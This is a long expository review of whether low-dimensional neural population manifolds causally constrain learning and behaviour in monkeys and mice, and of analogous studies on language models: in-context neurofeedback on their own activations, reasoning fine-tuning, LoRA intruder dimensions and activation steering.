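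## Whether population spaces are causally real

In most of the simulated networks, the directions that inputs could drive easily were also those in which activity naturally varied. When the modellers separated the two, the manifold stopped predicting learning. In the brain too, the manifold might limit what an animal can learn, or it might only tend to coincide with whatever sets that limit. Sadtler and colleagues took the stronger view in 2014, writing that low-dimensional projections of neural data are more than visualization tools because they "can reveal causal constraints on the activity attainable by networks of neurons".

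It helps to separate four claims about the manifold, from the weakest to the strongest:

- It summarises the data. Ten factors account for most of the variation that about 90 units share.
- It predicts learning. An experimenter who knows the manifold can say in advance which decoders a monkey will probably learn in a session.
- It reflects a limit imposed by the circuit. The brain's connections keep the animal from quickly producing patterns outside it.
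- Behaviour depends on it. Moving the population's activity from one point in the manifold to another would change what the animal does.

Researchers can compute a low-dimensional summary of neural activity from a recording alone. Most large sets of correlated measurements, such as share prices or weather readings, can be summarised in the same way, so the summary by itself is not evidence about causes.

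### What changing a decoder can show

In *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, Jazayeri and Afraz (2017) count a relation as causal if the experimenter sets one of the variables independently of everything else. Relations among variables that the experimenter only measures remain correlations, even if the experimenter also stimulates the brain.

In the 2014 experiment, the researchers chose the decoders, and the monkeys learned those inside the manifold better than those outside it. This is strong evidence that the manifold predicts learning, because the researchers had estimated it beforehand. But they never changed the manifold, so the experiment did not directly test whether it causes the difference in learning.

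The evidence for a limit imposed by the circuit is therefore indirect. Bayones and colleagues note that structure in population activity can come from the circuit's own dynamics or from the variables it encodes. A monkey steering a cursor in two dimensions might produce low-dimensional activity just because the task is simple. If that were the whole explanation, the missing patterns should have appeared once the monkey earned juice for producing them, but within a session they mostly did not. The constraint could have come from the connections within motor cortex, the inputs available to it, or the way the animal searched for a solution, and the decoder experiments can't distinguish among these possibilities.

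Decoder experiments are weakest as evidence that behaviour depends on the population's position in the manifold. The cursor's movement depends on that position only because the experimenters designed the decoder to use it. When a monkey moves its arm, the signals pass through the spinal cord instead of a decoder, and the spinal cord may respond to directions of activity that factor analysis misses. To find out, an experimenter has to change the activity directly and observe how the animal's behaviour changes, if at all.

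### Pushing activity on and off the manifold

Jazayeri and Afraz compare manipulating neural activity to manipulating a clock to learn how it works. A visitor from Mars who could move every atom in the clock would learn little by moving them one at a time. Turning a whole cogwheel, which moves many atoms while keeping their relative positions, would be more useful. They suggest that the counterpart in the brain is an on-manifold intervention, which moves the activity to another state that the neurons normally produce, while an off-manifold intervention moves it to a state that they don't.

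They use "manifold" to mean the set of states observed during a task, whatever its shape. This is closer to the repertoire than to the flat, unbounded subspace of the 2014 study. The table shows how they interpret four possible outcomes.

| | Behaviour changes selectively | Behaviour does not change |
|---|---|---|
| On-manifold intervention | The stimulated neurons contain what drives the behaviour, though a smaller group might be enough | The neurons' link with behaviour is a by-product, or the experimenter must include other neurons |
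| Off-manifold intervention | As above, and the directions in which activity left the manifold don't matter for this behaviour | Among the least informative results, because the neurons may matter only in states they normally reach |

An experiment on mouse premotor cortex, which Jazayeri and Afraz discuss, shows why a lack of effect can be misleading. When researchers silenced a large part of this area on one side of the brain, the neurons' activity still differed depending on which movement the mouse was planning. Silencing both sides strongly disrupted this activity, even after the researchers accounted for the larger volume of silenced tissue. The two sides normally work together and one could compensate for the other, so silencing only one side might have led someone to conclude that the area was unimportant.

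Off-manifold interventions can also succeed. Electrical stimulation of the visual cortex makes people see an unfamiliar flash, which suggests that the activity it evokes is unnatural. Yet strong stimulation makes animals look towards the corresponding place in the visual field, so whatever is unnatural about the activity evidently doesn't matter for directing the eyes.

An intervention can be on-manifold for a chosen group of neurons, but never for the brain as a whole. It always breaks the group's normal relation to other neurons, just as turning a cogwheel by hand breaks its normal relation to the rest of the clock. In the earlier example with three units, units 1 and 3 always rise and fall together, while units 1 and 2 vary separately. If an experimenter records only units 1 and 2, raising unit 1 alone looks natural, but it breaks the link between unit 1 and the unrecorded unit 3.

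A random push to neural activity is also unlikely to stay within the manifold. In a population of 10,000 neurons with a ten-dimensional manifold, about 3 percent of the push's length lies inside the manifold (the square root of 10/10,000). *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception* provides an indirect check. The researchers stimulated about a cubic millimetre of a visual area and created altered pictures that matched the stimulation's effect on perception. A scoring algorithm classed only 3 of the 20 pictures as natural images. The researchers concluded that the stimulation usually forced activity off its natural manifold but occasionally left it on the manifold.

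### Stimulating motor cortex during reaches

In *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022) stimulated the motor and premotor cortex of four monkeys while the animals reached for targets. The researchers wanted to distinguish three accounts of how motor cortex produces its activity. If it is a rich network that can generate patterns in many dimensions, most perturbations should set off long, complicated responses. If outside inputs hold the activity to a fixed path, the effects of every perturbation should fade quickly. If only a few directions govern how activity develops, a perturbation should have lasting effects only when part of it lies along those directions.

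Monkeys O and Q received optogenetic stimulation, which uses light to activate neurons that a virus has made light-sensitive. The light targeted excitatory cells at four sites and came on for 200 milliseconds at various points in the trial. Recordings covered between 205 and 246 neurons at each site. The light displaced neural activity by more than the greatest distance between any two states in normal reaching, but the displacement faded rapidly once the light went off. The reaches stayed the same, except for a modest delay in starting to move when the light stimulated premotor cortex just as the go signal appeared.

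The light shifted the activity for every reach by about the same amount, which preserved the differences between reaches. The group used principal component analysis to find the 16 to 18 dimensions that held most of the natural variance, and the shift overlapped with these more than a random shift would. A linear model fitted to normal reaches predicted that such a shift would fade slowly, but it disappeared rapidly.

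A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a population has two factors, s and c, which follow these rules:

sₜ₊₁ = 0.95 sₜ and cₜ₊₁ = 5 sₜ

Factor s fades slowly, and c is always about five times as large as s. Recordings of this network will show activity along a line that points almost entirely in the direction of c. A push along c has 98 percent of its length along that line, but it is gone one step later because c has no influence on the next step. A much smaller push along s changes both factors for a long time. The network's next state therefore depends on s, even though most of the variance is along c.

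O'Shea and colleagues think that something similar happens in motor cortex because excitatory and inhibitory cells are connected. Extra input to excitatory cells quickly raises the activity of both types. This shared rise can be very large, but it dies away as the two types cancel each other's effects. The group built networks of 1,500 to 2,500 units with both types of cell and confined the slow dynamics to one percent of the dimensions. Although they fitted the networks only to activity from trials without stimulation, the networks reproduced the large, short-lived response to the light.

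This accounts for the optogenetic results, but so would the idea that inputs hold the activity to a fixed path. To separate them, the group needed a stimulus that changed behaviour. In monkeys P and V they passed small electrical currents of 20 to 160 microamperes through an electrode, usually for 200 milliseconds, and recorded nearby neurons. Electrical stimulation also shifted the activity for all the reaches together. In some of the 21 sessions it did something else as well, drawing the states for different reaches towards one point. The group measured this with a contraction factor:

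contraction factor = variance among states with stimulation / variance without it

A value of 1 means the states stayed as far apart as usual, and 0 means they collapsed to a point. The contraction lasted hundreds of milliseconds after the current stopped. The fitted networks also predicted much of how the activity recovered, which counts against the idea that inputs simply force it back onto its path.

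Contraction should affect the arm because it reduces the differences that distinguish one reach from another. In primary motor cortex, stimulation during the reach changed the hand's velocity more in sessions with more contraction. Across 11 electrical sessions and one optogenetic site, contraction accounted for 63 percent of the variation in the size of that change (P = 0.002). The overall distance that stimulation moved the activity did not predict the effect on the hand. In premotor cortex, this relationship with contraction was weaker and not significant.

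This is better evidence that natural movement depends on particular directions in a population than any decoder experiment provides. But by Jazayeri and Afraz's rule, the link between contraction and movement is still a correlation, because the group set the current and only measured the contraction. An electrode in a sensitive spot might contract the activity more and also drive the spinal cord more strongly by another route. The group also used a model to infer which directions govern the dynamics, and never stimulated those directions selectively.

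The results also complicate the claim that behaviour depends on the manifold. Factor analysis identifies variation that units share, so the manifold it finds would probably include the joint rise of excitatory and inhibitory cells. Yet monkeys reached normally while the light pushed their activity far in this direction. If the model is right, only part of the space in which activity varies has much influence on the movement.

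### Moving activity along a line in the hypothalamus

The light and the currents in the monkey experiments acted on whatever cells they reached. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, chose individual cells in mice according to their role in the population. They studied a part of the hypothalamus involved in aggression, where earlier recordings had suggested a line attractor. A line attractor is a line of states to which activity returns after a disturbance. Activity can rest anywhere along the line, so its position could represent how aroused an animal is.

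Stimulating chosen cells requires a microscope that holds the mouse's head still, so the mouse can't fight. The group therefore let mice watch other mice fight. In separate recordings from freely moving animals, about 70 percent of the neurons that contributed to the line were the same whether a mouse was watching or fighting.

They fitted a model to the neural activity of each of nine mice while it watched other mice fight. Each model had a slow dimension along the line and a faster one at right angles to it. After removing the fighting mice, they used a laser to activate five of the observer's cells at a time, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart.

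In eight mice, the experimenters stimulated cells that contributed strongly to the slow dimension. Each pulse moved the activity along the line, and it then slipped only part of the way back, so the effects of successive pulses added up until about the third. In seven mice, they stimulated cells that contributed strongly to the fast dimension. The activity jumped off the line and then returned close to where it had been.

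The difference arises because the two dimensions decay at different rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the slow dimension keeps 98 percent of its value each second, the fast one keeps 80 percent, and each pulse adds 1 to both. If the pulses come 20 seconds apart, the slow dimension is still at 0.67 when the second pulse arrives, so that pulse raises it to 1.67 and the third raises it to 2.11. The fast dimension falls to about 0.01 between pulses, so each pulse starts almost from zero.

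The group also moved the activity along the line and then pushed it off the line. It returned to its new position rather than its original one, as expected if every point on the line is stable. Stimulating randomly chosen cells that belonged to neither dimension had no effect along either. Other slow-dimension neurons, more than 50 micrometres from any stimulated cell, showed the same build-up as the five stimulated cells, so the build-up was not just those five cells staying active by themselves after the pulse.

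These are direct interventions on a population's position, and they changed its later course as the model had predicted. This is the clearest evidence here that a population variable can have effects, but those effects were on neural activity. Neither kind of stimulation visibly changed the behaviour of the restrained mice, so the experiment can't show that aggression depends on position along the line.

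A companion study, *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, describes a line attractor in a group of neurons that control whether female mice are receptive to mating. Activity along the line correlated with how receptive each female was, but this does not establish that moving the activity along the line would make a female more receptive.

Vinograd and colleagues call their two kinds of stimulation on-manifold and off-manifold, but they use "manifold" to mean the line attractor. In the 2014 sense, both dimensions would probably count as inside the manifold, because activity naturally varies along both. The fast dimension, for instance, responds when an intruder enters the cage. *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations* suggests the terms "on-dynamics" and "off-dynamics" for changes that follow or depart from the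 activity's usual course. These terms describe the mouse experiment better, and they also fit the monkeys' failure to run their activity in reverse, which required familiar states in a new order.

### Disputes over flatness and dimension

Another objection is that the manifold depends too much on the experimenter's choices to be a real feature of the brain. The estimated number of dimensions changes with the task and the sample of neurons, and Sadtler and colleagues do not claim to know the true number for motor cortex. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* also raises the possibility that activity looks low-dimensional because most experiments use simple tasks.

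"Dimension" has two meanings, which an article in The Transmitter illustrates with a bowl. The bowl takes up three dimensions of space, so its embedding dimensionality is three. But two numbers are enough to specify a point on its surface, so its intrinsic dimensionality is two. Factor analysis fits a flat space to the data and therefore estimates the embedding dimensionality.

Even for simple neural codes, the number of variables needed to describe a population's activity can be much smaller than the number of dimensions in the flat subspace needed to capture it. Suppose that many neurons respond to the direction of a movement, with preferred directions spread evenly around a circle. Because only direction varies, the population's states form a closed loop. If each neuron's firing follows a cosine curve, the loop is a flat circle and fits in two dimensions. If each neuron has a narrower,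 bell-shaped tuning curve with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, a flat subspace needs eight dimensions to capture 95 percent of the variance, although a single angle still describes every state.

Perkins, Amematsro and colleagues (2023), in *An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding*, argue that motor cortex activity may span dozens or even hundreds of factors but visits very little of that space, and usually moves through each part in a particular direction. They also see the occupied region as far from flat, so even if two distant states both occur, the point halfway between them may never occur.

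The main example is a monkey turning a hand pedal. Neural activity follows one loop when the monkey pedals forwards and another when it pedals backwards. The loops seem to cross when plotted in two dimensions, but they are well separated in other dimensions. The middle of each loop stays empty, even when the monkey stops. Loops for different speeds spread into new dimensions and together form a tube that spans at least seven dimensions. Neural states that are far apart can also accompany similar movements, so no fixed direction in neural space reliably corresponds to hand velocity.

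To test these ideas, Perkins and colleagues built a decoder called MINT, which compares incoming spikes with a library of recorded paths. Across nine datasets, it outperformed every other decoder that makes explicit assumptions about the activity. It also outperformed more flexible machine-learning methods, which can learn the structure of the activity from data, in 37 of 42 comparisons. This supports the view that paths describe the recordings better than a flat space does, but the evidence about geometry is indirect. A decoder with a library of paths has an advantage when new movements resemble old ones. Perkins and colleagues found that both MINT and a more traditional method could fail to generalise to new tasks.

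None of this invalidates the 2014 result, because the flat estimate predicted which decoders the monkeys would tend to learn, whatever the manifold's true shape. If the estimate had been useless, it would have split the decoders into two arbitrary groups, with no reliable difference in how well the monkeys learned them.

A flat estimate also works in this experiment for a geometrical reason. Any curved manifold lies inside some flat subspace, as the bowl lies inside three-dimensional space. A pattern outside that subspace is also outside the curved manifold, so the "outside" label holds as long as the estimate includes enough dimensions. The "within" label is less reliable, because a pattern can lie in a part of the flat subspace where activity never occurs, like the air above the bowl. Such patterns should be harder to produce than the label implies, which would have narrowed the gap between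 the two kinds of decoder. Curvature may be one reason monkeys learned some within-manifold decoders poorly, and it fits the later finding that they mostly keep to the repertoire.

The flat estimate has therefore proved useful for linear decoders in a simple task over an hour or two, which doesn't establish that it is the best description of motor cortex. An estimate that followed the curves might predict learning better, but the 2014 study did not compare the two.

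### The wiring objection

A more basic objection, which even a perfect estimate of the manifold wouldn't answer, is that the manifold causes nothing. Neurons affect one another through synapses, and the manifold is a pattern in their correlations that only reflects this wiring. In line with this view, Wärnberg and Kumar explain the difficulty of outside-manifold learning by the number of synapses that would have to change. The mouse experiment also fits, since individuals with more stable line attractors had stronger functional connections among the neurons involved.

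The objection is strongest where different circuits produce the same manifold. Suppose units 1 and 3 excite each other with weight w and also receive outside inputs u₁ and u₃. Their activity r₁ and r₃ settles where

r₁ + r₃ = (u₁ + u₃) / (1 − w) and r₁ − r₃ = (u₁ − u₃) / (1 + w)

When two units excite each other with weight w = 0.9, their connections multiply the sum of their inputs by 10 and roughly halve any difference between them. The units therefore rise and fall together even if their inputs are unrelated. In a second circuit, the units are unconnected (w = 0), but upstream areas always send them the same signal. Factor analysis would find nearly the same manifold in both circuits.

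Now suppose a decoder rewards a difference of 1 between the units. In the connected circuit, the inputs must differ by 1.9, which is 19 times the input needed to raise the sum by 1. In the unconnected circuit, a difference of 1 takes no more input than a sum of 1, as long as upstream areas can send the units separate signals. If they can't, the animal can't succeed without changing its connections. Someone who knows only the manifold can't tell these cases apart.

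Philosophers who hold an interventionist view of causation reply that a variable is a cause if changing it would change the outcome, and if this relation is stable across a reasonable range of conditions. The variable doesn't have to belong to the smallest scale of description. A clock's cogwheel consists entirely of atoms, but turning it moves the hands, and its position explains their movement better than a list of atoms does. Similarly, the wiring can determine how a neural population behaves while the population's state determines what it does next.

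This reply works only if it doesn't matter which neurons an experimenter uses to change the population variable. For example, a factor that adds units 1 and 3 has the same value for the patterns (1, 0, 1), (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2). If an animal's muscles respond in the same way to all three, the factor is a good candidate for a cause. If they respond only to unit 1, the factor is merely correlated with the cause. Neither recordings nor on-manifold stimulation can distinguish these possibilities, because the two units are always equal in natural activity and on-manifold stimulation keeps them equal. An experimenter would have to make the units unequal while holding their sum constant, which is an off-manifold intervention.

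The optogenetic experiment in monkeys was a rough version of this test. It changed the firing of many cells by a large amount but preserved the differences between the states for different reaches, and the reaches stayed the same. The electrical experiment reduced those differences, and the reaches changed. A description using a few population directions accounts for both results, while the overall size of the change in firing does not. Stronger evidence would come from using different sets of cells to move the population to the same state and checking that the animal does the same thing each time.

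The reply works less well for the claim that the manifold limits learning. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* distinguishes between perturbing the activity in a circuit and altering the dynamics that produce it. The stimulation experiments perturbed activity, briefly moving the population's state. The 2014 claim is about which states the population can reach at all, and none of these experiments changed the set of reachable states and then measured learning.

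Simulations have come closest to testing this, and their results favour wiring over the manifold as the cause. The relation between the manifold and learning broke down when modellers gave the controller more output signals. By the interventionist standard, then, the case for calling the manifold's boundary a cause is weak, at least in those networks.

Researchers who stress wiring can accept that a population's position affects what it does next, since connections carry that effect, and those who defend population variables can accept that connections and inputs determine which positions are easy to reach. They still disagree about whether the manifold is needed to explain learning once the connections and inputs are known. Nobody can yet measure enough synapses in monkeys to settle this, so the manifold remains useful for choosing a decoder the animal can learn, even if it turns out to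 be only an indicator of what actually limits learning.

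## Whether language models also learn by reusing existing directions

Researchers can read every unit and connection weight in an artificial network and rerun an experiment on an identical copy, which they can't do with a monkey's brain. Language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, are now among the most studied of these networks. A few recent experiments test what a language model can learn to do with its own internal activity.

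Activation space has one axis for each unit in a network layer, so it is the counterpart of neural space. The layer's activity on one token is a point in this space. In GPT-OSS-20B, for example, that point has 2,880 coordinates.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a narrower set of examples. It changes the model's connection weights, whereas putting examples in the prompt changes only the model's input.

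### Labels computed from a model's own activity

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people see a signal computed from their brain activity and try to change it. They used short first-person descriptions of morally acceptable or unacceptable behaviour. For each sentence, they averaged the model's activations over all the tokens to get one point h, then projected it onto a direction w that they had chosen:

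a = wᵀh, and the label is 1 if a is above the median, otherwise 0

The prompt contained up to 256 labeled sentences. It described each label as a score of activity in the model's "brain" but did not reveal the direction.

The model then did one of three tasks. In the reporting task, it received a new sentence and had to give its label. In explicit control, it had to write a sentence that imitated label 0 or label 1. In implicit control, it got the same instruction, but the researchers filled in its reply with a randomly chosen sentence, so it could change its activations only through how it processed that text. The researchers swapped the two labels in half of the conditions to cancel any reaction to the digits themselves.

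The group tested principal components 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512 of the activations, where lower-numbered components explain more of the variance. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations to separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. Most of the components overlapped little or not at all with the probe's direction, which has a clear meaning.

The group scored control by taking the average of a when the model imitated label 1, subtracting the average when it imitated label 0, and dividing the difference by the spread of a. In an invented example, a strong direction has a spread of 4 and shifts by 4, while a weak one has a spread of 0.1 and shifts by 0.1. Both score 1, so a direction doesn't get a low score just because activity varies little along it.

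### Which directions the models could report and shift

Llama-3.1-8B reported its activations more accurately as the prompt included more examples. Its accuracy improved fastest for the probe's direction, and earlier components were easier to report than later ones. A linear classifier with full access to the activations did much better than the model, so the model used only part of the information in them.

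Control followed a similar order, with the largest shifts along the probe's direction and larger shifts along early components than late ones. The effects were much smaller in implicit control and close to zero in early layers. They tended to grow with layer depth and model size.

Each prompt also moved activity along directions it did not target. Li and colleagues measured selectivity by dividing the shift along the target direction by the average shift across the directions. The ratio was above 1 for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 and 512. They concluded that the part of activation space a model can control this way has between 32 and 128 dimensions.

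That estimate is rough because it depends on only seven tested components, with none between 32 and 128, and assumes that the untested components behave like their neighbours. The group also fitted the components to only 600 sentences, which can yield at most 599 components. Component 512 ranks near the bottom of these and may reflect those particular sentences more than the model.

Prompts aimed at an early component usually moved it less than prompts aimed at other directions did. The model therefore seems to shift a few strong directions almost regardless of which one defines the labels. The monkeys similarly produced useful and useless activity together, although nobody has shown that the causes are alike.

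### How close this comes to the monkey experiment

As in a BCI, the experimenters chose the readout, could calculate it exactly, and knew beforehand how activity naturally varied. But the monkeys saw the result of each attempt and could adjust over hundreds of trials, whereas the model read labelled examples and made a single attempt.

The monkeys' synapses could also change, while the model's weights stayed fixed, so in this respect the model is closer to the re-aiming theory. Li and colleagues suggest comparing their results with neurofeedback in animals given drugs that block long-term synaptic change.

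A model's activations can still form a new arrangement while its weights stay fixed. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers assigned arbitrary tokens to the points of a graph and gave models long sequences produced by random walks on it. With enough context, the models' activations came to reflect the graph's structure. This new arrangement may lie along directions the models already used, so it doesn't necessarily correspond to neural activity leaving the intrinsic manifold.

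The largest difference from the 2014 experiment is that all the principal components lie within the space where activations naturally vary, so none corresponds to an outside-manifold decoder. Component 512 is a weak direction inside that space, like the lowest-ranked component in the Yale scanner study.

Li and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with the 2014 result. That is reasonable for the general trend, since strong natural directions were easier to use in both studies. But a gradual decline from strong to weak directions is not evidence of a boundary.

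The largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, could sometimes push activity along the probe's direction beyond its usual range when it wrote its own sentences, whereas the monkeys mostly stayed within their repertoire. However, the usual range came from one set of moral scenarios, and the model may have written more extreme sentences than that set contained.

### Guessing from the text

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that a model could succeed without using any information about its activations. If sentences with label 1 are mostly about kindness, the model can continue the pattern by writing another sentence about kindness, and its activations will change accordingly. They argue that implicit control has the same weakness, because the model may already be preparing a sentence about kindness when the researchers replace its reply.

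Guessing from the text is a legitimate strategy when the question is reuse, because the paralysed volunteer who learned to aim away from the target also used a familiar behaviour that happened to produce the right activity. But guessing could explain why some directions are easier than others. A strong or meaningful direction probably separates sentences in a way that shows in their words, while a weak one may not. The ranking would then reflect how visible each direction is in text, which may differ from how easily the network can move its activity along it.

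To remove this possibility, Aoki's group told four models to repeat the same sentence for 50 turns and gave each reply a score from a probe. They rewarded high probe values in some sessions and low ones in others, and in a third set the scores were random. Sessions that rewarded high values differed significantly from those that rewarded low values, in the expected direction, in 45 of 120 tests, which covered both the activations and the models' own descriptions of the sentence. The effects were small and uneven, with 24 of the 45 coming from one of the three datasets and 19 from one of the four models. Because the group used only probes, these tests don't show whether variance matters.

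*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) used two models to separate guessing from control. One model wrote the sentences, and the other, the subject, only read them. The writer saw scores computed from the subject's activations. If access to its own activations helps a model, it should move its own scores more than an equally skilled writer can.

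The group estimated this from every pairing of five models:

expected effect = average + writer's skill + subject's susceptibility

Suppose, as an invented example, that the average effect is 6 points, one model's writing moves scores 10 points more than average, and its own scores move 2 points more than average. It should then move its own scores by 18 points, and only a larger shift would suggest an advantage in moving its own scores. In the experiment, Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, on a scale where 100 points covers nearly the whole normal range. Neither did significantly better than expected, and both could move other models' scores by similar amounts.

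A second experiment kept the sentence fixed. Three of ten models then moved their scores in the instructed direction, with differences of 1.8, 1.1 and 0.4 points between instructions to raise and to lower the score. Most of the movement in the first experiment therefore depended on the freedom to choose the text. The movement in the second experiment can't come from that choice, but it was very small.

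### The missing contrast

Baldelli and colleagues also came closest to comparing directions inside and outside the natural range of activity. They ranked the principal components of activations on 20,000 sentences and drew random directions from three bands: components 20 to 199, 200 to 999, and 1,000 to 2,999. They kept the directions whose scores were hardest to predict from simple features of the text, which reduced the problem of guessing but, as the successful writers show, did not remove it. The main results average these bands together with other kinds of readout, such as how sharply the activity turns from one token to the next, so they can't show whether the later bands were harder to control.

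*Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) compares changes within the strongest components of activation space with changes drawn from the whole space, but the researchers add these changes themselves and the model does not learn. No published experiment appears to have directly copied the 2014 design by having a language model learn readouts that start out equally difficult, some inside its natural activity and some outside it.

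The meaning of "outside the manifold" is also less clear for a language model. In neural recordings, factor analysis sets aside the variation that neurons don't share, and much of that is noise. A language model's activations have no comparable noise, because the same text gives essentially the same activations. Even the weakest component reflects some difference between texts, so an experimenter would have to decide how little variance a direction must have to count as outside.

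### What fine-tuning should favour

Fine-tuning changes weights, so it resembles learning that involves synapses more closely than prompting does. But training software calculates how each weight affects the error, which an animal can't do. With a correct error signal, Feulner and Clopath's simulated networks learned both kinds of decoder equally well.

The gradient-descent account still predicts faster learning along existing directions, but with enough training a language model should be able to develop new ones. If fine-tuning were found to reuse existing directions, that would therefore not show that it is limited to them.

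### An old direction with a new effect

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) report the clearest candidate for reuse in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They compared a base model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a version that another developer had fine-tuned to reason step by step. The fine-tuned model sometimes backtracks, abandoning one line of reasoning and trying another, often after writing "Wait".

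The group collected reasoning texts from the fine-tuned model and had another language model mark where it backtracked. They then ran the base model on the same texts and calculated a direction:

v = average activations shortly before backtracking − average activations overall

The best place to measure was about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began. When the group added v to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text, the model backtracked more. Adding v to the base model's activations produced no backtracking, even though v came from that model.

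The same calculation on the fine-tuned model gave a similar direction. The cosine of the angle between the two was about 0.74, whereas two random directions in such a large space would have a cosine near 0. The base model's direction, v, did not work simply by making words such as "wait" more likely. It hardly pointed towards those words in the model's output weights, which convert activations into word probabilities.

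This resembles reassociation, in which monkeys use old activity patterns for new movements. In the monkey experiments, however, the experimenter fixed the decoder and the animal changed when it produced each pattern. In the language model, a similar pattern was present before and after training, but its effect on the later layers changed, so fine-tuning seems to have changed the equivalent of the BCI decoder.

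The evidence is also narrower than in the monkey studies. Golub and colleagues compared the whole repertoire before and after learning, while Ward and colleagues found one shared direction in one pair of models. Activity along that direction was common throughout the texts and did not reliably indicate when the model would backtrack. Adding random noise also made the model write "Wait" somewhat more often, though adding the chosen direction had a much stronger effect. Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking, so other parts of the mechanism could be new.

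*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) emphasises reorganisation instead. It treats a model's activations during step-by-step reasoning as a system that switches between a few modes, each with its own rule for how the activations change. Across sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, models fine-tuned for reasoning had more distinct switching patterns than their base models. Transferring the fine-tuned models' dynamics into base models improved performance on hard problems.

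These findings are compatible with reuse of existing directions, because a network could pass through familiar states in a new order. Monkeys could not reverse the order of their neural activity within an hour or two, so fine-tuning may be able to reorder activity in ways that short-term learning in animals can't. The comparison is uneven because fine-tuning can alter the connections that determine the order.

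Researchers can also search more broadly for new directions by comparing a model's features before and after fine-tuning. A feature here is a direction that is active on some texts and not others, and an algorithm estimates a large dictionary of features from the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that it is hard to tell which features of a fine-tuned model come from the fine-tuning. One remedy is to adapt the dictionary in stages, first to the base model on the fine-tuning texts, then to the fine-tuned model on the original kind of text, and last to the fine-tuned model on the fine-tuning texts. This helps separate features that appear because the text is new from features that appear because the weights changed.

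Some apparent differences between two models come partly from how the dictionary learns. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes how researchers showed this by changing the dictionary's training objective and testing the method on artificial data. A count of "new" features is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning created them.

### New directions in the weights

An older line of work found that fine-tuning needs surprisingly few adjustments. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, kept a model's original weights θ₀ and allowed them to change only through a short list of numbers z:

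θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here P is a fixed random matrix that spreads the numbers in z over all the weights. With 200 numbers in z, the RoBERTa model reached 90 percent of the performance of full fine-tuning on one task. This result shows that a small number of adjustments is enough, but because the 200 directions were random, it doesn't show that the model reused directions in which its activity already varied.

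That work helped to motivate low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap and widely used form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The number r sets the rank of the change, and α sets its scale. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts a million weights, while LoRA with r = 8 adjusts 16,000.

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) asked whether the two methods change a network in the same way. They split each weight matrix into singular vectors, which are directions ordered by how strongly the matrix amplifies activity along them. After LoRA, some of the top vectors were "intruder dimensions", which resembled none of the original vectors. Full fine-tuning produced almost none, and LoRA produced fewer when its rank was very high.

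Intruder dimensions are weaker evidence against reuse than they first appear, because "new" has a weaker meaning here than in the monkey experiments. An outside-manifold pattern lies partly outside the span of the ten factors, whereas a full set of singular vectors spans the whole space, so an intruder dimension is a mixture of many old vectors. An equal mixture of 100 perpendicular vectors, for example, has a cosine of only 0.1 with each of them.

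At full strength, the intruder dimensions also seem to contribute little to the new task and to interfere with old abilities. In one LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics, the group reduced the largest intruder in each matrix to 30 percent of its strength. Test accuracy fell by 0.1 percent, and the damage fine-tuning had done to the model's original language ability fell by a third. Weakening original vectors of similar strength made that damage worse.

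More fundamentally, both studies concern weights, and a low-dimensional change in weights is different from low-dimensional activity. In the earlier example with three units, natural activity lies in a plane because units 1 and 3 are always equal. Consider a layer that takes this activity x as its input and adds a change of rank one to its output:

ΔW = uvᵀ, so the change in output is u(vᵀx)

If v is (1, 0, −1)/√2, then vᵀx is zero for every natural pattern, and even a large change in the weights has no effect on the activity. If v is (1, 0, 1)/√2 and u is (1, 0, −1)/√2, a change of the same size makes the activity of units 1 and 3 differ, which takes it out of the plane. Adding 0.1 times the identity matrix is a full-rank change, but it only adds a tenth of each natural pattern to the output, so output that started in the plane stays there.

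The singular vectors of a weight matrix therefore cannot show on their own whether fine-tuning has produced new patterns of activity in a model. To treat intruder dimensions as the counterpart of new neural patterns, researchers would need to measure how far activations move along them on ordinary text and check whether the base model's activations already vary in those directions.

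## Steering language models along directions they already use

Steering changes a model's activations directly while it runs, without changing its weights as fine-tuning does. Engineers may be right to steer models along directions the models already use, but most of the evidence for this rule has to come from models. The monkey experiments give it little support, even though the 2014 finding that monkeys learn fastest inside the manifold seems to suggest it.

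### Computing and adding a steering vector

Researchers usually compute a steering vector, v, much as Ward and colleagues computed their backtracking direction. They run the model on two sets of texts, one associated with a behaviour and one not, and subtract the second set's average activations at one layer from the first set's.

While the model generates new text, they add the vector to its activations at that layer:

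h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's own activation and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour.

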